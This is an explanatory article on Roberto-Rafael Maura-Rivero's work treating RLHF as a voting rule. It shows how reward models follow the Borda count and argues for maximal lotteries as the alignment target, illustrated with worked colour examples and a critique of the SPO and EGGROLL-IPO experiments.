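# Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero on social choice theory for aggregating preferences in RLHF

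## Maura-Rivero's research and the voting rule that standard RLHF follows

Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero is an economist who studies how to train language models on the preferences of people who disagree. He has pursued a doctorate in econometrics, microeconomics and machine learning at the London School of Economics (LSE), and he was a candidate on the 2025–26 job market. He has also been a student researcher at Google DeepMind and an applied scientist intern at Amazon. He lists interests in social science for AI and in AI for economics. The first group includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting a language model to people's judgements, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways to combine individual preferences. The second includes causal inference and econometrics with images and text.

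Three of his papers concern AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (January 2025) treats RLHF as an election with a poorly chosen voting rule. It proposes replacing that rule with the maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average in majority votes. His co-authors were Marc Lanctot and Francesco Visin of Google DeepMind and Kate Larson of DeepMind and the University of Waterloo. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, from the same month, addresses the separate problem of combining several reward scores into one. His co-authors on it included Visin, as well as Chirag Nagpal and Roma Patel of Google. The third paper concerns EGGROLL-IPO, a method for training a model towards a maximal lottery.

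### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF begins with people choosing between answers. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers to it, and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a function r that gives each answer a score. The usual fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of an annotator preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

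P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. The developer finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons.

The next stage trains the language model itself, treated as a policy, which is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards answers with high reward. Without a penalty, all the probability would end up on the top-scoring answer, so developers add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), includes a closed formula for the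 ideal policy, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr). Here r is the answer's reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty.

Maura-Rivero treats the annotators in this procedure as voters, whereas the usual reading treats them as noisy instruments for measuring an answer's true quality. The candidates are the possible answers to a prompt, up to some maximum length. Training takes in the voters' preferences and returns a distribution over the candidates, which makes the trained model a probabilistic social choice function, a voting rule that assigns each candidate a probability. Alignment then means choosing a rule with good properties and training the model to come close to it. Several earlier papers share this view, including Dai and Fleisig's *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), which also describes differences between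 social choice and RLHF that may change how well-known voting theorems apply.

### Why the reward ranks answers by Borda count

A developer who uses standard RLHF is already using the Borda count, perhaps without noticing. This voting rule scores each option by the total number of head-to-head votes it wins against all other options. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell connected the Borda count to RLHF, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues build on their theorem. Halpern and colleagues trace the central mathematical identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

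The argument is short. Suppose the developer knows, for every pair, the share p(a, b) of people who prefer a to b, and suppose the reward model can give each answer any score at all. At the best fit, a small change in r(a) no longer improves the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) is zero. That derivative is the sum, over all rivals b, of σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b). Setting it to zero gives

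Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

The right-hand side is the Borda count of a, divided by the number of voters. The left-hand side is the value that the fitted scores predict for that quantity. The fitted scores must therefore match each answer's total, but they can be wrong about any particular pair.

These totals also determine how the rewards rank the answers. Adding one half to each side, for the comparison of a with itself, makes the left-hand side f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z. The function f is the same for every answer and increases with t, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

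The running example in *Jackpot!* has five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets five votes against green and two against blue, for a total of seven. Blue gets three votes against each rival, for a total of six. Green gets two votes, both against blue. Red is therefore the Borda winner, although three of the five people rank blue first.

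Solving the equations above for this case gives red a reward 0.31 higher than blue's, and blue a reward 1.24 higher than green's. The fitted scores miss on all three pairs, and on one of them they reverse the majority:

| Comparison | People who agree | Prediction from the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

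Red's predicted total is still correct. Red wins 1.00 + 0.40 = 1.40 votes per person in reality, and the predicted figure is 0.82 + 0.58 = 1.40.

How much of this reaches the finished model depends on the KL penalty. Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume that the penalty is negligible, so the model answers red nearly every time. They accept that real training may stop short of this, but they see that as a further worry, because the result is then partway between the top-scoring answer and the habits of an unaligned pretrained model. They liken the pretrained model to a random dictatorship, a rule that draws one person at random and adopts that person's first choice (here with more weight for people who wrote more of the training text). Suppose the starting model says blue 60% of the time and red 40%, in line with people's first choices. Even with a modest gap in reward, the closed formula raises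 red to 47% at β = 1 and to 93% at β = 10, where the penalty is weaker.

### What goes wrong, and whether it is wrong

Blue is the Condorcet winner in this example, meaning that it beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Neither the Borda count nor the reward model is Condorcet-consistent.

Without green on the list, blue beats red by three votes to two, and RLHF trains the model to say blue. No one has changed their mind about red and blue, yet the winner depends on whether green, which nobody ranks first, is an option. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the requirement that the collective comparison of two options not depend on how people rank a third. Strictly, that definition keeps the options fixed and varies the rankings, but RLHF violates it in that case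 too. If the two people who like red best move green from second place to last, blue's count rises to eight while red's stays at seven.

Xu and colleagues claimed the opposite in 2023, that RLHF satisfies IIA. Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain that the two groups use the same name for different properties. Xu and colleagues use the sense that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which IIA means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever other options are available. They regard this property as a defect, because adding "feline" to a choice between "cat" and "dog" should draw support only from "cat".

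Red may not be the wrong answer, since none of the five puts it last and two put blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that is broadly acceptable and that no group strongly opposes. They also give the standard complaint that such a rule favors bland answers over distinctive ones. A company with millions of users might well prefer the compromise, so the majority argument alone does little to settle which answer is better.

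The dependence on green is harder to defend, because green's weight in the result depends partly on how the data happened to be collected. Halpern and colleagues define an answer's Borda score as its chance of beating another answer drawn at random from whatever distribution the developer samples. Red then outranks blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. Language models readily produce many paraphrases of the same weak answer, and people's preferences don't determine how many of them end up in the data.

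A different difficulty arises when no Condorcet winner exists. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Majorities of two to one prefer red to blue, blue to green, and green to red. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no set of scores can represent it. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show this in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* by adding up the reward gaps around the cycle. Under Bradley–Terry, a two-thirds majority requires a gap of log 2, about 0.69, so the three gaps would have to total 3 log 2, about 2.08. But the gaps between any three scores total zero around the cycle, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

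The best fit gives all three colours the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. In real training, one colour will get a slightly higher reward by chance, and a policy with a weak KL penalty will drift towards it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that an even mixture would reflect this group better. A strong KL penalty limits the drift, but only by keeping the model close to its starting point.

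A large set of answers probably contains at least one cycle. Relying on a result by Liu and colleagues, Xiao, Shi and colleagues report in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows, even with just three annotators. But a cycle among mediocre answers does little harm if one answer beats them all. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), Liu and colleagues prove that a missing Condorcet winner implies a cycle, and they note that a cycle can exist even when there is a Condorcet winner.

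### How far the diagnosis reaches

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently. Real reward models are trained on a sparse sample of comparisons and use one set of parameters to score every answer to every prompt. The theorem therefore describes deployed systems less accurately, and their restrictions can make them do worse than Borda. If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the Borda count ranks the two correctly. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge and colleagues studied rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features of an answer, and proved that such a reward can reverse even a unanimous preference. Because the same few weights have to fit all the comparisons, the best fit may get the unanimous pair wrong in order to match the others better. The proof does not show how often this happens.

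More detailed features only partly solve the problem. Dong and colleagues split the reward model's error into a part that comes from treating different answers as alike and a part that comes from cycles. More detailed features reduce the first part but tend to increase the second, because answers that the model can tell apart can also form cycles. In their experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

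Maura-Rivero's diagnosis depends on how developers record disagreement. The theorem takes as its input the share of people who prefer each answer in a pair. If the developer instead takes a majority vote on each pair and records only the winner, every share becomes 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda count is the number of rivals it beats by majority. Ranking answers by this number is the Copeland rule, which always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. In the colour example, blue now has two wins, red one and green none, so blue gets the highest reward. (An answer that never loses has no finite best score, but a small penalty on large scores fixes this without changing the order.) Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments preprocess their labels this way, so the Borda diagnosis is wrong for those systems.

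Xiao and colleagues go further and defend ordinary RLHF. In practice, they note, usually only one annotator labels each pair, so the recorded share is 0 or 1 without any vote. They prove that in this case the reward model gives the top score to the Condorcet winner whenever the data contain one. They call this property "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labelling, and recommend the majority-vote version for developers who collect several labels per pair.

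The weak point of this defence is the phrase "whenever the data contain one". The Condorcet winner it refers to is the winner in the recorded labels, and a single annotator may not side with the majority. Suppose one of the same five people, drawn at random each time, labels each of the three pairs. Blue, which most of them put first, wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Red always beats green and beats blue 40% of the time, so red is the recorded winner in 40% of cases. The remaining 24% produce a cycle, although the group as a whole has none. The theorem holds in all of these cases, so it does not guarantee that the majority's first choice wins.

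A reward model may also pool single labels from similar prompts, because it has to generalise across prompts. If a thousand prompts pose nearly the same question and a different annotator judges each, the model will probably fit one set of scores to all thousand labels. The pooled labels give the share of annotators who prefer one response to another, so the Borda result applies again.

Majority labelling addresses the complaint that RLHF ignores majorities without requiring a new training method. However, it gives a 51–49 split the same label as a unanimous verdict. It also doesn't resolve cycles. Ana, Bob and Carla's majority labels give each colour one win, so the Copeland rule produces a three-way tie. IIA fails as well, because red would beat blue if green were removed. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that some such failure is unavoidable, because with three or more options,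 any deterministic rule that satisfies IIA and always respects unanimous preferences must make one voter a dictator. Maura-Rivero's remaining criticism is therefore mostly about cycles and the practice of choosing a single best answer when the group has none. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) makes the same objection to choosing the top Borda answer in such cases, arguing that a deterministic policy cannot express a lack of consensus.

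## The maximal lottery as the target of alignment

Maura-Rivero wants to replace the Borda count with the maximal lottery. Brandt, in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, credits this voting rule to Germain Kreweras, who proposed it in 1965, and to Peter Fishburn, who arrived at it independently in 1984. The rule needs only the results of head-to-head votes, the kind of data developers already collect for RLHF.

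### Majority margins as a game

The majority margin M(a, b) is the number of people who prefer a to b, minus the number who prefer b to a. The margin matrix lists this figure for every pair. For the five people in the colour example, the margins are:

| | Against red | Against green | Against blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | +5 | −1 |
| Green | −5 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Now let two players each name a colour in secret. The first player scores the margin of her colour over her opponent's, and the opponent scores the negative of that. Both may choose at random. A lottery p is maximal if its expected score is never negative, whatever lottery q the opponent uses:

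Σ p(a) M(a, b) q(b) ≥ 0 for every q, summing over all pairs of options

A maximal lottery always exists. The game is the same for both players, so neither can guarantee a score above zero, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each can guarantee zero. Linear programming can find one efficiently when the list of options is short enough to write down.

In the colour example, the maximal lottery chooses blue every time. Blue's row has no negative entry, and any lottery that gives weight to red or green has a negative expected score against blue. The same reasoning applies to every Condorcet winner, so maximal lotteries are Condorcet-consistent. The Borda count, by contrast, picks red in this example.

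The rule randomises when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose four people rank a, b, c; three rank b, c, a; and two rank c, a, b. Then a beats b by a margin of 3, b beats c by 5, and c beats a by 1. Every option now loses to another, so the lottery has to break even against all three:

- against a: p(c) − 3p(b) = 0
- against b: 3p(a) − 5p(c) = 0
- against c: 5p(b) − p(a) = 0

The solution is 5/9 for a, 1/9 for b and 3/9 for c. In a three-way cycle like this one, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

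Option a predictably gets the highest probability, since its only defeat is by a single vote. It is more surprising that c gets three times as much probability as b, when only two people rank c first, against three for b, and c's Borda count is 7 against b's 10. This happens because c is the only option that beats a. The probabilities depend on how the options fare against one another, so they are a poor guide to how many people support each one.

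Ties can produce several maximal lotteries, but Brandt notes that the lottery is almost always unique, for example when the number of voters is odd.

### From win rates to a training objective

A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to write out the matrix. The main theorem of *Jackpot!* turns the rule into something a developer can train towards. Let W(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b, plus half the share who are indifferent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the maximal lottery is the policy π that solves

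max over π, min over π′, of Σ π(a) W(a, b) π′(b)

(The formula is misprinted in the main text of their paper, and this is the appendix version.) In words, the policy's lowest win rate against any rival policy π′ must be as high as possible.

The proof is short. With n people, the shares who prefer a, prefer b and are indifferent add up to 1, so M(a, b)/n = 2W(a, b) − 1. For blue against red, the win rate is 0.6 and the margin per person is 0.2. The relation still holds after averaging over the answers that two policies produce, because each policy's probabilities sum to 1. The expected margin is therefore the expected win rate, rescaled and shifted by a constant, so the same policy is best under either measure.

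This objective closely resembles that of Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023. NLHF trains a policy whose answers are preferred at least as often as those of any rival policy in head-to-head comparisons, without first reducing the preferences to one score per answer. As Maura-Rivero and colleagues write it, however, the NLHF objective counts only strict preferences and omits the half-weight for indifference.

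Omitting the half-weight for indifference can change the result. Suppose 40% of people prefer a to b, 30% prefer b to a, and 30% don't mind. With the half-weight, a has a win rate of 55% and gets probability 1. Without it, an indifferent person counts as a loss for the policy whenever the policy and its rival give different answers. If identical answers still count as a tie, the policy then gets its highest guaranteed win rate by answering b a third of the time, even though a wins the majority vote.

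In practice developers observe choices, and annotators with no preference usually have to pick an answer. A corollary in *Jackpot!* shows that if these annotators choose at random, NLHF applied to observed choices has the maximal lottery as its target. In the example, a gets the 40% who prefer it plus half of the 30% who are indifferent, so its observed share is already 55%. The assumption of random choice can easily fail, however. If the interface always showed b first and every indifferent annotator picked the first answer, b would appear to win by 60% to 40%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend randomising the order of the answers.

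The equivalence also requires training without a KL penalty. With a penalty, NLHF produces a compromise between the maximal lottery and the starting model. Suppose the only options are red and blue, 60% of people prefer blue, and the starting model outputs blue 60% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the equilibrium policy outputs blue about 80% of the time, whereas the maximal lottery would output it every time.

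NLHF tolerates considerable error in the estimated preferences when a Condorcet winner exists. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, prove that the policy still selects that winner as long as the estimates put every pair on the correct side of 50%. For example, estimating 90% where the true preference is 55% does not change the selection. In a cycle, the sizes of the margins matter because they determine the probability of each response.

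### When no single text beats all the others

One objection is that a Condorcet winner among all possible texts is very unlikely, because someone could always reword a summary of the French Revolution in a way that a few more people like. Maura-Rivero and colleagues answer with the Smith set, the smallest non-empty group of options in which every member beats every option outside the group. This set always exists. For the French Revolution it might contain many good summaries, and the researchers consider any of them adequate.

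The maximal lottery never gives an answer from outside the Smith set if no pair of answers is exactly tied. Suppose a policy sometimes gives an answer from outside. A rival could choose among the answers inside the set in the same proportions as the policy, and never give one from outside. The two would tie on average when both answers came from inside, and a majority would prefer the rival's answer the rest of the time, so the policy would lose. If the policy never gave an answer from inside, any member of the set would beat it. Shi and colleagues add that, in practice, the preference model's estimates for "a over b" and "b over a" must sum to 1, which several models in use don't guarantee.

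Membership of the Smith set is a weak standard, though. Suppose three people rank four summaries: a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; and c, d, a, b. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to a, so the Smith set contains all four, even though all three people prefer c to d. The maximal lottery never picks d, and picks a, b and c with probability one third each.

### What the uniqueness theorem proves

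Arrow's theorem rules out a satisfactory deterministic rule, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues present the maximal lottery as the only probabilistic rule that avoids this impossibility. They rely on a theorem from Brandl and Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), but that theorem is narrower than their description suggests.

Brandl and Brandt study collective preferences between lotteries. They keep three requirements similar to Arrow's: IIA, respect for unanimous preferences, and equal treatment of all voters. They drop his requirement that the collective preference be transitive. Arrow needed transitivity to rule out cycles, which can leave a group with no best option. A best lottery exists even without transitivity, provided that preferences are continuous and behave sensibly when two lotteries are mixed. Under these conditions, exactly one rule meets the three requirements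 if people may rank the basic options in any way. Under this rule, the group prefers lottery p to lottery q when p has a positive expected margin over q, and the maximal lottery is the group's top choice.

The theorem also restricts how individuals compare lotteries. Each person must prefer the lottery that is more likely to give the better result when one option is drawn from each. Someone who ranks A, B, C, D is then indifferent between getting C for certain and a coin toss between A and D, however bad D is. Brandl and Brandt cite experimental support for this kind of preference. They also show that if people instead maximise expected utility, as economists usually assume, the three requirements are compatible only when each person sorts the options into two grades, in which case the rule is approval voting.

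Their version of IIA requires that the collective comparison of two lotteries depend only on how people rank the options in those lotteries. The probabilities in the winning lottery can still depend on a third option. In the nine-voter example, a beats b by six votes to three, so removing c raises a's probability from 5/9 to 1 and lowers b's from 1/9 to 0.

A weaker guarantee does hold, in that removing an option with zero probability leaves the lottery unchanged. Brandl and Brandt illustrate this with 100 delegates choosing between four budget proposals. The maximal lottery gives A and B a sixth each, C two thirds and D nothing, and these probabilities stay the same if D's sponsors withdraw it. The Borda count lacks this guarantee, which is why the presence of green could make red win.

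### Average satisfaction

These results concern fairness between options. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how satisfied people are on average. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction a method delivers. A distortion of 3 means, in the worst case, the best policy would satisfy people three times as well on average as the method's policy.

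In their model, each person assigns each answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A parameter η sets how sharply choices respond to differences in value. When η is 10, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 almost always picks the first, while someone who values them at 0.01 and 0 picks the first 52.5% of the time.

Pairwise choices therefore carry some information about intensity, but not enough. Suppose 47 people in 1,000 value x at 1 and y at 0, and the other 953 value y at 0.01 and x at 0. With η at 10, y wins 50.03% of comparisons, so the maximal lottery always gives y, although x would provide nearly five times as much average satisfaction.

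No method can avoid losses of this size. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about η/2 when η is large. The maximal lottery achieves this bound, and standard RLHF does worse:

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery / NLHF | about η/2 | about η/2 |
| RLHF | at least about η, at most of order η² | can grow exponentially in η |

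With a KL limit, the benchmark is the best policy that stays equally close to the starting model. In this setting, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently. This result is the strongest argument for Maura-Rivero's target, because developers normally keep the policy close to its starting point. But distortion is a worst-case measure, so the bounds don't measure how much satisfaction ordinary RLHF loses on typical prompts. The analysis also treats one prompt at a time and assumes the policy can take any form, so it leaves out errors in generalising between prompts.

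### What the lottery ignores

Intensity remains a problem even without noisy choices. Suppose Ana, Bob and Carla must choose a leader. Each values leading at 1, being led by someone else at 0, and having no leader at 0.1. Two of the three prefer no leader to any given candidate, so "no leader" is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. But all three would prefer to draw the leader at random, which would be worth a third to each.

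Brandl and Brandt's requirement of respecting unanimity doesn't prevent this outcome. They assume that individuals compare single draws, so Ana prefers "no leader" to a random leader because it beats one two times in three. The concern about intensity is old in voting theory. *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* describes a majority that would rather toss a coin between Smith and Jones than accept Brown, who would otherwise win. But the problem is partly the data. The three rankings would be the same if having no leader were worth 0.9 to everyone, and then it would be the right choice. Any rule that uses only rankings must give the same result in both cases.

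The maximal lottery can also leave minorities unrepresented. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* considers two groups of almost equal size that prefer different answers. The maximal lottery always gives the slightly larger group's answer, and if a few people change sides, it always gives the other one. The paper proposes that an answer's probability should be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. The maximal lottery fails this test however small the fraction, because it can give a minority's favourite answer zero probability.

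Random dictatorship passes the test perfectly, because each answer's probability equals the share of people who rank it first. In the nine-voter example, it gives a, b and c probabilities of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. But pairwise data don't contain enough information to implement it. If half the population ranks a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank b, a, c and the other half c, a, b, but then b has half the first choices and a has none. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* therefore estimates which group sizes are compatible with the data and builds an approximately proportional policy from that estimate.

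Proportionality isn't always desirable. If 2% of annotators favour a dangerous answer, random dictatorship gives it to one user in fifty. A 51–49 split seems a good reason to vary the answer to a question about taste, but probably not to one about medicine. The maximal lottery applies majority rule to both kinds of question.

The same paper lists a less familiar defect, which is that greater support for an answer can reduce its probability. If two people join the nine-voter example, one ranking b, a, c and the other c, a, b, their votes cancel out and a stays at 5/9. If the first of them then moves a to the top, a's margin over b grows from 3 to 5, and a's probability falls to 5/11. The larger margin over b helps c, because b is the only option that beats c. Under Borda count, greater support never hurts an answer.

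Near-duplicates are a smaller problem for the maximal lottery than for RLHF. Halpern and colleagues report that exact copies of an answer don't affect the lottery, but that near-copies can, however close they are. When the original lottery is unique, a close enough copy mostly takes probability from the answer it resembles, so users get the same content in different words. In a near-tie, though, a near-copy can change the content. If 50.5% of people prefer x to y, a rewording of y that wins over one person in a hundred can beat both x and y, and the reply then switches from x's content to y's. A developer who samples many paraphrases of y is more likely to find such a rewording. Paraphrases of a clearly inferior answer have no effect.

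Some researchers want the policy to reproduce the spread of opinion exactly, so that an answer with 51% support has a 51% chance of being given. Shi and colleagues call this preference matching and ask whether a different payoff in the NLHF game could achieve it. They prove that no smooth function of the pairwise preference shares works for every target distribution, even when people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. The proof assumes that the payoff doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. A suitable payoff exists if that dependence is allowed, but for a language model the number is enormous and unknown. The obstacle is specific to the game-theoretic approach, since Shi and colleagues point to a modified form of RLHF that achieves preference matching under Bradley–Terry.

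## Training a model towards a maximal lottery

To train a model towards the maximal lottery, Maura-Rivero and colleagues use Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), an algorithm that Gokul Swamy and colleagues published in 2024. It repeats three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the prompt from the current policy.
2. Reward each answer with its average win rate against the other answers in the sample.
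3. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, so that answers with high rewards become more likely.

The final policy is an even mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

SPO and RLHF both score every answer, but SPO's scores change with the policy during training, while RLHF's stay fixed. In the five-person colour example, suppose the policy starts by naming each colour a third of the time. Counting a tie as half a win, red then wins 63% of its comparisons, blue 57% and green 30%. Red's share grows at first, as it would under the Borda count. But green's share falls fastest, and once it drops below a fifth of the answers, blue scores higher than red. From then on the policy moves towards blue, the Condorcet winner.

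In Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle, the rewards keep shifting. When the policy mostly answers red, green earns the most reward; when green becomes common, blue does, and then red again. Averaging the policy over the rounds smooths out these swings. As *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) explains, the proof that SPO reaches the equilibrium applies to this averaged policy. To use that policy exactly, a developer would have to keep the model from every round and pick one at random for each reply.

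### The favourite-colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested SPO against RLHF on the pretrained version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, without instruction tuning. The prompt asked for a favourite colour and ended just before the colour word, so the model only had to supply "red", "blue" or "green". For each population of imaginary voters, the researchers generated 2,048 comparisons by drawing two colours and one voter at random and recording which colour that voter preferred. The RLHF arm fitted a reward model to these comparisons. Both arms updated the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

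| Population | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Five voters, three colours | Red, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
| Same five voters, without green | Blue, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
| Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle | Green, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first row tests majority rule, and the first two rows together test IIA. RLHF switched from blue to red when green became available, while SPO gave blue both times. When majority preferences formed a cycle, RLHF's choice of green was arbitrary.

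These results match the theory, but the two arms differed in more than the voting rule. SPO took the percentage of voters who preferred one colour to another from a table, and a further rule made any colour beat any answer that wasn't a colour. RLHF had to learn its scores from examples. This difference probably doesn't explain RLHF's failure in the majority case, because even a perfectly fitted reward model ranks red first. But it means the experiment leaves out the hardest part of SPO in practice, which is estimating the win rates.

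The training settings also differed. SPO ran for 30 epochs with a batch size of 128, while RLHF ran for 4 epochs with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate five times as high. SPO had an increased entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many answers, while RLHF had none. For SPO, the researchers also filled 10% of each batch with colours drawn uniformly at random.

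That matters for the cycle, because an entropy bonus by itself pushes a policy towards a probability of one third for each colour, which is also the maximal lottery in this case. The bonus would probably have helped RLHF too, since a well-fitted reward model gives the three colours almost equal scores. An uneven cycle would have been a better test. For the nine voters in the previous section, the maximal lottery is 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9, and an entropy bonus alone can't produce those probabilities. The majority result doesn't have this problem, because there the bonus worked against the answer that SPO reached.

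Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude from the second experiment that maximal lottery methods satisfy IIA, but they tested only a population with a Condorcet winner. Removing a losing option cannot change the Condorcet winner, so any method that selects that winner will pass the test. In a cycle, removing an option can change the maximal lottery itself, as the nine-voter example showed.

The experiments also use only one prompt and one-word answers, so they can't show whether the method generalises between prompts or works on long texts. Training can force the model to try all three colours, but not every possible essay. Later work on this exploration problem includes *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), which adds a deliberate search for informative answers to Nash-style training and reports better results than existing RLHF and NLHF methods with the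 same amount of compute.

### Meaning, context and change

Maura-Rivero and colleagues list limitations that concern the preferences more than the training. They ask what it means for someone to prefer one answer to another, and whether showing people pairs of sentences is a good way to find out. They suggest that microeconomics, which has long studied how to infer preferences from choices, could help. They also warn that an unrepresentative sample of annotators would align the model with the wrong preferences, no matter how good the voting rule is.

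A second difficulty is that a reply suited to a comedy show may be wrong in an office. *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (2025) proposes a method that adapts to the user's context and keeps the good properties of the maximal lottery. The method builds on an urn process of the kind Brandl and Brandt studied. The urn contains balls labelled with the options. In each round, a random voter compares two balls drawn from the urn, the loser gets the winner's label, and both go back. Occasionally a ball gets a random label. Over many rounds, the winners' frequencies approach a maximal lottery.

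Such a process never has to stop, so it could also follow changes in people's values, the third limitation in *Jackpot!*. Maura-Rivero and colleagues want future versions to update continuously without shifting abruptly or letting hostile participants steer the model. Freedman (2026) proposes a different approach in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, in which small personalised reward models vote as a jury on candidate answers. Developers update the jury as values change, without repeating the expensive pretraining.

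### EGGROLL-IPO

Maura-Rivero later co-wrote *EGGROLL-IPO* with Lamerton, Sarkar and others, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning about who should supply the preferences. *EGGROLL-IPO* criticises leading AI companies for aligning their models to constitutions and specifications that the companies write themselves. It describes this as an organisational choice that the technology doesn't require, but argues that standard RLHF reinforces it because the machines doing the training have to exchange huge arrays of numbers. This prevents many separate participants from contributing computing power and their own preferences to one shared model.

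Evolution strategies need far less communication. Each worker makes a small random change to the model's weights, runs the changed model and reports a single number, its fitness. The update is

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (fitness × random change)

so changes that scored well count for more. Workers can recreate one another's random changes from shared seeds, which means that only the fitness numbers have to travel.

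The method used to be too slow for large models, because generating and applying a full set of random changes for every worker takes a lot of computation. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which reduces that computation. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a full random change needs almost 17 million numbers, whereas EGGROLL can build one from two lists of 4,096 numbers. Averaging many of these very simple changes produces a more complex one. Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold increase in training throughput over ordinary evolution strategies for models with billions of parameters and large numbers of workers.

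The obvious way to measure fitness is to score the worker's answer +1 if it wins a comparison and −1 if it loses. Lamerton and colleagues object that this leads back to the Borda count. They are right if the rival answers come from a fixed pool, because the average fitness is then the answer's average margin against the pool. If the rivals come from the current policy, the average fitness is instead the SPO reward on a different scale.

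Lamerton and colleagues use the online Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) loss instead. This method samples two answers from the current policy and asks which is better. Let ρ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the other, compared with the starting model. The loss is (ρ − 1/(2τ))², where τ is the weight of the KL penalty. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, proved that the expected gradient of this loss is the same as the self-play update in the preference game with a KL penalty. Its solution is therefore the equilibrium of the penalised game. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, give the condition that this equilibrium satisfies for every pair of answers:

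log[π(y)/π(y′)] − log[π₀(y)/π₀(y′)] = [W(y, π) − W(y′, π)] / τ

Here π₀ is the starting model, and W(y, π) is the win rate of answer y against the policy's own answers.

Lamerton and colleagues say that online IPO targets the maximal lottery, but, as with NLHF, this holds only when the penalty is small. Solving the condition for the five voters, with a starting model that names each colour equally often, gives:

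| Penalty weight τ | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

At τ = 1 red is still ahead, as under the Borda count. Calandriello and colleagues got their best IPO results with τ = 1, so this isn't an extreme setting.

EGGROLL-IPO describes three controlled experiments, which cover cyclic preferences, IIA and convergence on whole sequences of text. Lamerton and colleagues report that the IPO fitness outperformed the ±1 fitness in all three, with EGGROLL as the optimiser in both arms. This is a cleaner comparison than the one in *Jackpot!*, where several settings changed at once. However, only the abstract appears to be public, and it omits the scores, model sizes, penalty weights and source of the rival answers for the ±1 fitness. That source determines whether the baseline was a Borda rule.

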